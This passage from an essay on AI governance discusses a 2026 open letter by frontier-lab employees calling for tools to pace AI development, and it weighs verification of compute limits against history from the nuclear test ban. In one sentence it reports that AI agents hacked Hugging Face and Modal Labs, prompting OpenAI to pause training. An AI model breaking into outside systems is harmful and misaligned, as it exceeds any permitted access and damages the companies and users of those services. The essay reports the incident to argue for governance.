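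On July 28, 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. About 1,100 people had signed it that day and nearly 1,400 had by mid-September, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

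The text, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks for the ability to slow down later, without calling for a slowdown now. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also hacked Modal Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had made the company pause its training, and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)).

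The signatories do well on the second test, since they want somebody to fund the missing research, but less well on the first. Leicht points out that the industry hasn't agreed on whether pacing would limit capabilities, computing power or the share of resources that goes into new models. Engineers can't build a monitor until they know what claim it has to confirm. "The tools aren't ready" could also become a respectable reason to put off every agreement, as weak seismology became a reason to put off the test ban.

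Public money for the tools is hard to find. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's own pilot, which re-runs computations from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and a testbed run by another company, Lucid Computing. A government-funded team tries to defeat the verification methods on Lucid's testbed, controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. That is a good way to find out whether a method works, although Amodo sells engineering in this field and has a reason to sound hopeful. After the early test ban talks, the US government spent $18 million a year on basic seismology, roughly $200 million in today's money. A government that called AI limits unverifiable and spent far less than that on verification would have trouble passing the second test.

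The third test would be uncomfortable for both governments. American officials who want inspectors in Chinese data centers would have to accept Chinese inspectors in data centers in Virginia and Texas, including those that do military work. The United States balked at a similar bargain with the Soviets in 1987.

The United States and China could prepare for the fourth test now by agreeing in writing on what result would satisfy them. Engineers from both countries might hide 20 forbidden training runs among 200 ordinary jobs in a shared data center. They might count a method as adequate if it finds at least 18 of the forbidden runs, wrongly flags no more than two ordinary jobs, and reveals nothing else about the ordinary jobs. An official who still called the limit unverifiable after a successful trial would have to explain what the trial had missed.
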